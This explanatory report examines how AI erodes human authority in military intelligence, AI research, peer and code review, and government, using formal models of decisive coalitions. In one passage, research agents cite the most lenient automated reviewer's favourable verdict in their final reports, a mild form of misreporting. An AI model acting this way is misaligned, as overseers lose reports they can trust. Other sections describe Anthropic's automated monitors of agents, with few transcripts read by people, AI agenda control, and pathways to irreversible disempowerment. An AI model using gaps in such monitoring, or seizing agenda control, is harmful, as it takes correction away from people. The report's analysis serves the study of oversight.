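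An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the operation was due to begin, when they looked at the intelligence more closely.

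CNN's sources were anonymous, and its reporters could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. One source said the report "almost started a war", but nobody can know how China would have reacted. The US defence department would not discuss the case. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* includes a statement from an official that the department was committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence.

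Automation bias may explain the analyst's mistake, but not why other people believed the report, because they did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that the analyst had put the finding into a format that military decision-makers are used to trusting. Even an officer highly sceptical of AI would have had no reason to be more careful than usual. The error entered at the second of the six steps above and looked like ordinary intelligence by the fifth.

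Human review stopped the operation, but only at the last moment. Mistakes that nobody looks into do not reach the news, so this case cannot show how often review works. One of CNN's sources said similar errors had happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Some older officials blamed pressure to produce reports faster, and several sources said young analysts in particular trusted the tools too readily, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Different parts of the government also use different tools, with no common standard for checking their output, as Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports.

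### Cadets and the public

Experiments on how military personnel treat AI advice are rare. In an early study, run in 2022 and published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn instead tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and those who knew most were better at judging when to use it. However, only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

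In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. Each participant learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at each picture.

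In most rounds the participant then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. To measure reliance on AI, they used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture:

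| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The public over-relied on the AI more than twice as often as the cadets did. This could be partly because the cadets were better at the task. With only two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. But even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, the public had an 18.2% chance of following the AI when it was wrong, compared with 8.3% for cadets.

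Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups under-relied on the AI far more often than they over-relied on it. The under-reliance figures look too high. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so a rate of 44.4% of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten of its correct recommendations. According to the paper, the analysis counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. However, 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and received AI advice in 44% of them, which gives 519 rounds with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, which would mean that much of the apparent aversion to the AI was agreement with it.

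The cadets did best at taking account of whether an adviser had been tested. Over all the rounds, they changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. It hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The public made no clear distinction between tested and untested advisers. Officers who respond to evidence of testing are less likely to trust a poor system merely because it is new.

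Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, but they cannot prove it, because cadets differ from the public in other ways and took the survey three years later. The participants sat safely at a screen with the evidence in front of them, whereas an officer reading the report about the Chinese ship could not compare the cargo with a picture. The experiment also did not test errors of omission.

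### Does the faster side win?

Military officials defend rapid adoption of AI by arguing that the United States must not fall behind China or another adversary that might always be a step ahead. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, the fastest military will win the AI race, regardless of who has the best model. This argument implies that a side that waits for human review may lose to one that does not.

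Suppose a mobile missile launcher fires and drives away 15 minutes later. An army that takes eight minutes to find it and aim, and another ten to review the strike, is three minutes too late. A rival that skips the review hits the launcher with seven minutes to spare. Each army then has a reason to delegate, whether or not the other does, like the two banks in the earlier game.

Better software makes this pressure stronger. If preparing a strike takes 590 minutes and reviewing it takes ten, dropping the review cuts the total time by less than 2%. Once software cuts preparation to ten minutes, the review takes half the total time, and a commander looking for more speed will notice it first.

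There is good evidence that rivals want such software. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests for proposals that China's armed forces published in 2023 and 2024, covering AI for command, intelligence and targeting. These requests show what the armed forces hope to buy, but not that they have such systems or would let them attack without approval.

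The argument also depends on how much time there is to act. It is strong for a missile that will hit a ship in 20 seconds, but weak for a cargo ship that takes days to cross an ocean. Boarding the Chinese vessel a few hours sooner would have gained the United States almost nothing.

Having little time to decide can also lead to friendly fire. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew, after the battery's software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The operators were in the loop, but they believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide, so they had little chance of finding the mistake. A CNN source who knows current American policy said there was no real guidance on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

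A supporter of faster weapons could answer that people under pressure make things worse. When the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected this. The two cases are evidence against hurried review. They don't show whether an army should remove the reviewer or give her more time, which will often depend on whether the decision to fire can wait.

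The risk of escalation is a stronger objection to the rivalry argument, because a side can win an exchange of fire and still end up worse off if it starts a war it did not want. If each side's systems respond to the other's within seconds, a false alarm could lead to a real attack before any leader knows about it, much as trading programs amplified one another's sales in 2010. With a delay, an army will miss some targets, but both governments will have time to discover a mistake.

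Commanders have their own reasons to keep control. A weapon that behaves unpredictably can endanger nearby troops and ruin a plan, and a commander may have to answer for what it does. A bank manager under competitive pressure rarely has such a direct interest in stopping the software. Yet a general can keep control of a campaign while the officers below lose theirs. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing orders could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An operator who obeyed would be following orders, not showing automation bias. Weapons that select their own targets also remove the soldier who could refuse an order to fire.

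Rivals may also prefer to limit the race. Some Chinese officials have privately discussed forms of arms control for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, told the paper that China seemed more interested in talking about AI than about nuclear weapons or missile defence, because it recognised that it was behind. China's interest might therefore fade if it caught up.

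### Rules on weapons and on advice

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the defence department reissued in 2023. It requires these weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many of them before the military develops or fields them. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Depending on the weapon, a commander may exercise enough judgement by deciding where and when to switch it on.

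The directive governs weapons, so it would not have covered an analyst using a chatbot. American policy has mainly encouraged such use. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to remove bureaucratic barriers and make AI models available to three million military and civilian staff. More than 1.3 million had used the department's GenAI.mil platform within five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. In May the department announced that eight companies had agreed to supply AI for its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). That phrase allows any legal use, including uses that a supplier might have preferred to rule out.

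Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. Its mandate called for a report to the convention's 2026 review conference. A May 2025 draft would have states detect, correct or mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". A separate political declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to understand the limits of military AI. Unlike the directive, it covers AI advice as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding.

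For nuclear weapons, the promises are firmer but still voluntary. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them, but they set up no way to check. A president could keep that promise and still act on a false warning that software had produced. American policy in 2022 partly addressed this by promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. To keep that promise, officials would have to know which warnings and reports AI had helped to write, which in the case of the Chinese ship they learned when aircraft were already in the air.

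## Research: more results than people can check

Scientists mostly rely on results they have not checked themselves. This works as long as someone with the right expertise has checked them first. AI systems can now produce code, proofs and papers faster than experts can check them. Some of the most detailed evidence of this comes from AI companies, which use their own models to help build the next ones.

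A research project has four parts that people can delegate separately:

- choosing the question
- running the work, such as writing code and carrying out experiments
- checking whether the results are right
- deciding which results to publish or build into a product.

A researcher who lets AI run her experiments still controls the project if she chooses the questions and can tell good results from bad ones. She loses some of that control when she receives more results than she can examine. She then has to accept some on trust or let software choose which ones she sees. Letting software choose gives it agenda control, the power to decide which options reach the people who make the choice.

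### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and none had reached AL5.

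To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Claude then studied how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Because these ratings came from Anthropic's own model, they may be too generous or too strict. If the errors were the same in February and July, the rise between those months is more reliable than the 26% itself. The index may also miss thinking and conversations that nobody wrote down.

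A high rating does not show who has effective authority over the result. One supervisor at AL4 might read every line of the AI's work, while another might glance at a summary.

People at Anthropic see very little of what its AI agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened each action in advance and blocked roughly 21,000 of about a billion that month. Another automated system examined the agents' work afterwards. Mint reports that each week it flagged about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and passed about 50 to people.

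People therefore read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and software chose which ones. By comparison, the loan officer with 20 flagged files saw one in 20 of the day's applications. If nearly all the flags are trivial, reading the 50 worst cases may be enough to deal with the serious ones. To find out what the monitors had missed, staff would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

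### Who sets the research priorities

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

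By that account, OpenAI has delegated much of the running of its research but kept the decisions. Its agents do 3.1 days of work for each day a person works. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure also gives an idea of how much there is to check. If a researcher needed two hours to check a day of an agent's work, checking 3.1 days' worth would take 6.2 hours, most of her working day.

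Individual use also varies widely around the average. Fortune (2026) reports that a few OpenAI researchers run many agents comfortably, while most use them more sparingly and hesitantly. Several teams have stopped holding office hours in which staff helped researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work. This saves time, but the staff who ran those sessions may now hear less about what goes wrong in researchers' experiments.

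People may also find it harder to justify choosing the next step themselves. Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in research sessions with people's choices. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better than the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. A researcher who knows this has good reason to follow the model's suggestions, and if she keeps following them, she may end up directing the project in name only. But choosing a single step is a much smaller decision than choosing which problem to study. Anthropic still regards people as better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends.

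### Two papers that experts rejected

An experiment with AI agents supports Anthropic's view that people still have better research judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for running experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

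They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The authors found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own and a few minor results interesting.

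The agents failed mainly at judging what their results meant. They tested good ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, saw no effect and dropped the ideas. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit for the model unspent. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after a few it tried had failed.

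Automated referees caught many of these problems. Each agent could send drafts to a copy of the model instructed to act as a referee, which never recommended acceptance. It noticed the hand-picked data, for example, but listed this among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running a better experiment. Kirgis and colleagues cannot say whether the referee could recognise good research, because it judged only two papers, both weak, and might have rejected any paper.

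Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on a repeat of one project, but Kirgis and colleagues still plan to test newer models.

Kirgis and colleagues' result is compatible with Claude leading 26% of Anthropic's research. An agent that fails at open-ended questions may do very well on tasks with a clear target, such as making a program run faster, and the researchers do not know how much of AI development consists of each kind of work.

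### How much AI has sped up Anthropic's research

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A more recent outside assessment found faster progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its report on 5 November. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

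Both claims involve doubling, but Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with Anthropic's earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, the pace without it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace, so AI makes the research about 1.6 times as fast. That is below the doubling Anthropic denied in August. The calculation ignores any help AI already gave before October 2025, so the full effect could be larger.

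METR's benchmark index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Allowing for such doubts, METR estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model guessed in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

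Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. According to Globaia, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable.

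Even partial access lets outsiders find faults. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support its case. Among other problems, the report cited a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

### Refereeing 722 mathematics manuscripts

In mathematics, computers can solve part of the checking problem because they can verify a proof completely. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. If a referee needed 40 hours for each, checking them all would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. A hundred referees could finish in a little over seven weeks, but only if they did nothing else and between them knew all the fields involved.

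Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and the basic axioms, barring a fault in the checker. A referee no longer has to search a long argument for gaps, which may be the slowest part of her work. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

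She still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one the manuscript claims to prove. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), which cannot be negative. A formula copied carelessly from a textbook could therefore change its meaning, and Lean would correctly verify the wrong theorem. An author could also define an object so strictly that no such object exists, which would make every statement about it trivially true.

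A formal proof also does not show whether a result is new, interesting or useful. Suppose 500 of the 722 manuscripts had complete Lean proofs, and a referee needed eight hours on each of these to check what had been proved and whether it was new. If the other 222 still took 40 hours each, the total would fall to 12,880 hours, or about seven working years. Most of that time would go on the manuscripts without formal proofs, which OpenAI warned could contain errors.

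Most sciences have nothing like Lean. Software can confirm that an experiment's code runs and gives the same numbers each time. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study supplied a program that reproduced their results, but reproducing them could not show that the hand-picked data were a fair test.

### What conference review can filter out

Most fields rely on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before publication. It was unreliable at AI conferences even before AI-written papers became common. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, had two separate committees review the same set of papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

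This kind of error matters more when papers are easy to produce. Suppose that a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance. A researcher who spends six months writing one will probably have it rejected. A company that generates 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, if the decisions are independent, and it doesn't have to mention the rejections. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI openly did something similar when it submitted three AI-generated manuscripts to a conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

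Conferences could use AI reviewers to keep up with submissions. The agents' experience is somewhat encouraging, since their automated referees raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But one free reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts that the other tools criticised heavily, and both agents cited the favourable verdict in their final reports. An author who can consult several automated reviewers can easily quote the most lenient. If a conference relied on the lenient tool, its organisers would have formal authority over decisions that the tool had effectively made.

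### Who reviews AI-written code

Software companies have gone further than conferences in automating review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

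The company reached its target in the tenth month. Review changed as well:

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that received a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

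AI caused only part of the increase in output. The researchers' preferred estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same months, is that using AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46. This figure is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. Other firms would probably gain less, since this company paid for unlimited use of the tools and its managers were unusually enthusiastic.

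For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. The number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Based on the percentages in the table, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number that received a written comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, but most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. The records do not show whether reviewers had read the code they approved this way.

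The code did not get obviously worse. Changes that developers later undid, known as reverts, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results suggest that the company had been reviewing some changes more thoroughly than it needed to, or that the AI reviewers were doing a reasonable job. However, He and colleagues note that their measures would miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Developers may also take longer to find a reason to undo a change that nobody examined closely.

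Open-source projects, in which volunteers and companies share code publicly, show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. When people do review AI-written code, though, it may take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

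Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. A company with this bottleneck gains little from writing code faster unless it hires more reviewers, reviews less or lets AI review more. The company in He and colleagues' study did all three to some extent but relied mostly on AI. Code review also teaches colleagues how a program works, so a team that reviews less may have fewer people who understand it. Knight Capital's engineers needed more than 45 minutes to trace a fault in code their own colleagues had written, and engineers facing a similar failure in AI-written code might be reading it for the first time.

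## How losses in separate sectors add up and become hard to reverse

People outside an institution can often correct it after its own staff have lost effective authority. A software company whose engineers no longer understand its code can hire better engineers, and a bank that lends badly still has to answer to regulators and courts. Gradual marginalisation becomes much harder to stop if these outsiders are losing effective authority too.

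Comparing losses in a bank, a court and an army requires a common measure. Moon and Boudreaux, of the American non-profit research organisation RAND, propose one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

### Decisive coalitions

A decisive coalition is a group of decision-makers who can settle an outcome whatever the others want. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. On a five-seat committee that decides by majority, any four members form a decisive coalition, but only groups of three are minimal.

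Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking three things over time:

- how decisive coalitions are distributed among the members
- how many members the minimal coalitions have
- how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems.

They also describe three routes by which people lose influence. An institution can remove people from decisions (human disenfranchisement), give AI systems a say of their own (AI enfranchisement), or let AI systems control which options people choose from (agenda control).

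Removing people shrinks the smallest group that can make a decision. If a committee that decides by majority vote goes from five people to three, any two of them can decide, and if it goes to one, that person decides alone. This can happen without any AI system having a vote, for example because software now does the preparatory work that the other members used to do.

### Giving AI systems seats on a committee

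Under majority rule, a committee of five has ten minimal coalitions, because there are ten ways to choose three members from five. Suppose AI systems take over the seats one at a time:

| AI seats | Minimal coalitions with only people | Mixed | With only AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, nine of the ten minimal coalitions include an AI system. The three people can still pass anything they all agree on, and the AI systems need at least one person's vote to pass anything. With three AI seats, the AI systems can pass a decision without any human votes. The two remaining people cannot pass a decision by themselves or block one that all three AI systems support.

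Counting coalitions can understate the influence of AI systems because it ignores how often members agree. Suppose the two AI seats run on the same model and always vote alike, while each of the three people is equally likely to vote yes or no. The AI systems cannot form a majority alone, but they lose only when all three people oppose them, so they get their way in seven votes out of eight. Two people who always voted together would have the same power.

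Researchers using these measures also have to decide who actually influences decisions. The loan officer who approves 400 recommendations a day is formally part of every decision, but removing her would change very few of them. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI system handles. Override rates alone can mislead, as they did with the bail judges.

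### A shortlist of three

Now suppose that people hold all five seats, but an AI system reads the ten available options and puts three of them on the agenda. The committee still has ten minimal coalitions of three people each, but it can no longer choose any of the other seven options.

This gives the AI system a great deal of influence, even over people who agree about what they want. Suppose all five members rank the ten options in the same order. If the system shortlists their eighth, ninth and tenth choices, they will vote unanimously for the eighth. In the same way, the system can get them to choose any option except the two they like least.

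Researchers could correct the count by treating the AI system as a member whose agreement every option needs, so that each minimal coalition consists of three people and the system. To do this, they would have to know that the system had drawn up the shortlist and that the committee could not add to it. Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, because people do not know about the options they never see.

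A shortlist from an AI system can also widen people's choices, for example by giving the members three good options when they would have thought of only two. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Power Shift* recommends this use of AI and says that firms get better results when AI generates several options instead of a single answer. In its example, a retailer's software found promising employees in unexpected parts of the company. The article was published in collaboration with TCS, an IT company that sells AI services, so it is not independent evidence of the benefits. In its account, executives would also decide when staff must act on the software's suggestions, which would take authority from those staff even if the options improved.

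### One coalition that decides everything

Moon and Boudreaux describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, meaning that it can settle the choice whatever everyone else wants. *Graph Aggregation* (2016), a paper on combining individual views into a collective one, sets out the mathematics. The condition is that whenever two groups are each decisive, the members they share are decisive too. Majority rule does not meet this condition. In a five-person committee, Ann, Bob and Carol can outvote Dan and Eve, and Carol, Dan and Eve can outvote Ann and Bob, but Carol, the only member of both groups, cannot decide alone.

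When the condition holds, there is only one minimal decisive coalition, and a group is decisive exactly when it contains that coalition. If one side is also decisive however the members split into two sides, the minimal coalition has just one member, whom social choice theorists call a dictator.

A five-person committee that requires unanimity has a single minimal coalition, the whole committee, even if its members have ceded no power to AI. Anyone monitoring an institution therefore has to look at who belongs to the remaining coalition as well as how many coalitions remain.

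Even a coalition made up only of AI systems need not be permanent. If AI systems hold three of a committee's five seats, the two human members cannot vote them off, but a parliament could abolish the committee. People's loss of control over the committee becomes irreversible only if they have also lost control of every body that could change its rules. In most countries, the state is the most important of these bodies.

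### Why governments need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve citizens partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, work in government offices, serve in the army and obey most laws voluntarily. This gives citizens implicit influence in addition to their votes. States had a reason to pay for schools when they needed an educated workforce, and to extend political rights when they needed a motivated army. Even a dictatorship needs human police, who may refuse an order or let someone else overthrow the government.

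AI could weaken each of these forms of dependence. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from wages and workers' spending, and 20% from company profits. A general strike threatens most of its income. If AI systems later do most of the work and the proportions reverse, a strike threatens only about a fifth, so the government loses less by ignoring it. Police robots would not refuse to break up the strike, and surveillance software might identify the organisers before it began. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post, similarly argues that surveillance, production without human labour, and autonomous weapons would all give governments more power while reducing their need for the population.

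Citizens would still have their votes, but votes might not protect them once the state no longer needed their work. Politicians court retired people for their votes, even though they usually pay less tax than workers and do not serve in the army. However, these pensioners live in states that still depend on workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that needed neither workers nor pensioners to find it easier to roll back civil liberties. No modern state has stopped needing its citizens' work, so nobody can check how long elections would protect people in one that had.

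AI could also weaken governments. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from the idea that a free society needs a balance between a capable state and a population able to restrain it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work, could upset this balance by making the state despotic, or by giving companies and other private groups so much power that the state loses its legitimacy. Citizens of a weakened state might keep full control of a government that has little power.

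### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument by comparing AI-funded governments with "rentier states", which rely largely on outside income such as oil revenue. According to rentier state theory, a government that collects little tax has less need to bargain with taxpayers and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Citizens who pay no tax also become less involved in politics.

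Political scientists have long disputed how much of this pattern oil explains. Bad government may instead cause dependence on oil, because a badly governed country may fail to develop other industries. Comparing oil states with other states at one point in time cannot separate the two explanations. A better test would follow each country from before it had oil revenue.

Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it has remained one. It kept taxing its people heavily, so it never fully became a rentier state. Norway is only one case, but it suggests that oil wealth does not by itself destroy democratic institutions, and that a government can choose to stay dependent on its taxpayers. By analogy, citizens might be safer in countries that have strong democratic institutions before AI brings in much revenue.

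The comparison may also understate the danger from AI, because an oil state still needs people to staff its army, police and ministries. On the other hand, oil money often goes straight to the government, through royalties or a state-owned company. AI profits would normally go to private firms first, and some of those firms could threaten to leave. A government that relied on this money might therefore depend on a few companies instead of becoming independent of everyone.

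### Whom an obedient AI system obeys

Even if developers could make AI systems that always obeyed their users, that obedience would protect only the control of whoever gives the orders. A clerk who receives an unlawful order can delay it, leak it or resign, while a perfectly obedient AI system would carry it out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, warns that an obedient bureaucracy run by AI would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton" and avoid human checks.

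Giving everyone an obedient AI system would spread this power more widely. The Carnegie Endowment also describes AI agents that could help citizens detect manipulation and organise against governments or companies that overreach. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes a way for groups to control AI systems together. It treats an AI system as a procedure for combining many people's preferences, so theorists can judge it by the criteria they use for voting rules. If an AI member of the five-seat committee faithfully represented thousands of residents, it might give people more control than the member it replaced.

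But the users of obedient systems would still compete with each other. In the game between the two banks, both would still delegate even if their software followed orders exactly. An obedient system can also end up with agenda control. If a minister asks for the best three of ten policies, the system has to decide what "best" means, and she never sees the other seven.

Obedient AI systems would still make it easier to reverse course. Boudreaux points out that if AI systems were in control, they would have to decide to hand power back. Obedient systems would hand it back when told to, as long as the people with the authority to give that order wanted to give it.

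### How one sector weakens correction in another

Sectors can keep each other in check. Governments regulate markets, and the press and voters restrain governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm from one sector to another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

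A remedy in one sector can also leave people more exposed in another. Suppose AI drives down wages and the government makes up the difference with a basic income. People keep their standard of living, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes and could threaten to stop the payments. At the same time, AI may be weakening their influence over that government.

A chain from bank lending to parliament shows how a loss might spread, and how much of the argument still lacks evidence:

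| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Banks buy important AI systems from outside suppliers | Fairly good: British financial firms reported a clear rise between the 2024 and 2026 surveys |
| Banks understand these systems less well than their own | Fairly good, although firms were describing themselves |
| Regulators use AI agents to supervise financial firms | Partial: Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is building one, but nobody has shown that its staff will defer to it |
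| The regulator's agents miss the same faults as the banks | Conjecture: this could happen if both used similar models |
| Parliament hears of no problem and leaves the rules alone, while suppliers lobby against change | Conjecture for AI lending, although other industries have lobbied successfully |

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step towards permanent disempowerment needs separate evidence, because support for one step does not establish the next. If each of these five links independently had an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance. But Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that blocking one pathway can leave others open, so a weak link in this chain does not show that people's control of lending is safe.

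Someone outside the chain can also break it. The applicant in the SCHUFA case went to court, and the ruling did not depend on a regulator's software detecting a fault.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) estimates how quickly such losses could build up. In its account, governments keep spending on visible crises and neglect slower problems. Experts on those slower problems leave, which gives officials more reason to delegate to AI. In the paper's simulation, people's ability to challenge decisions falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, not from data on how quickly real governments have lost expertise.

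### If people still own the capital

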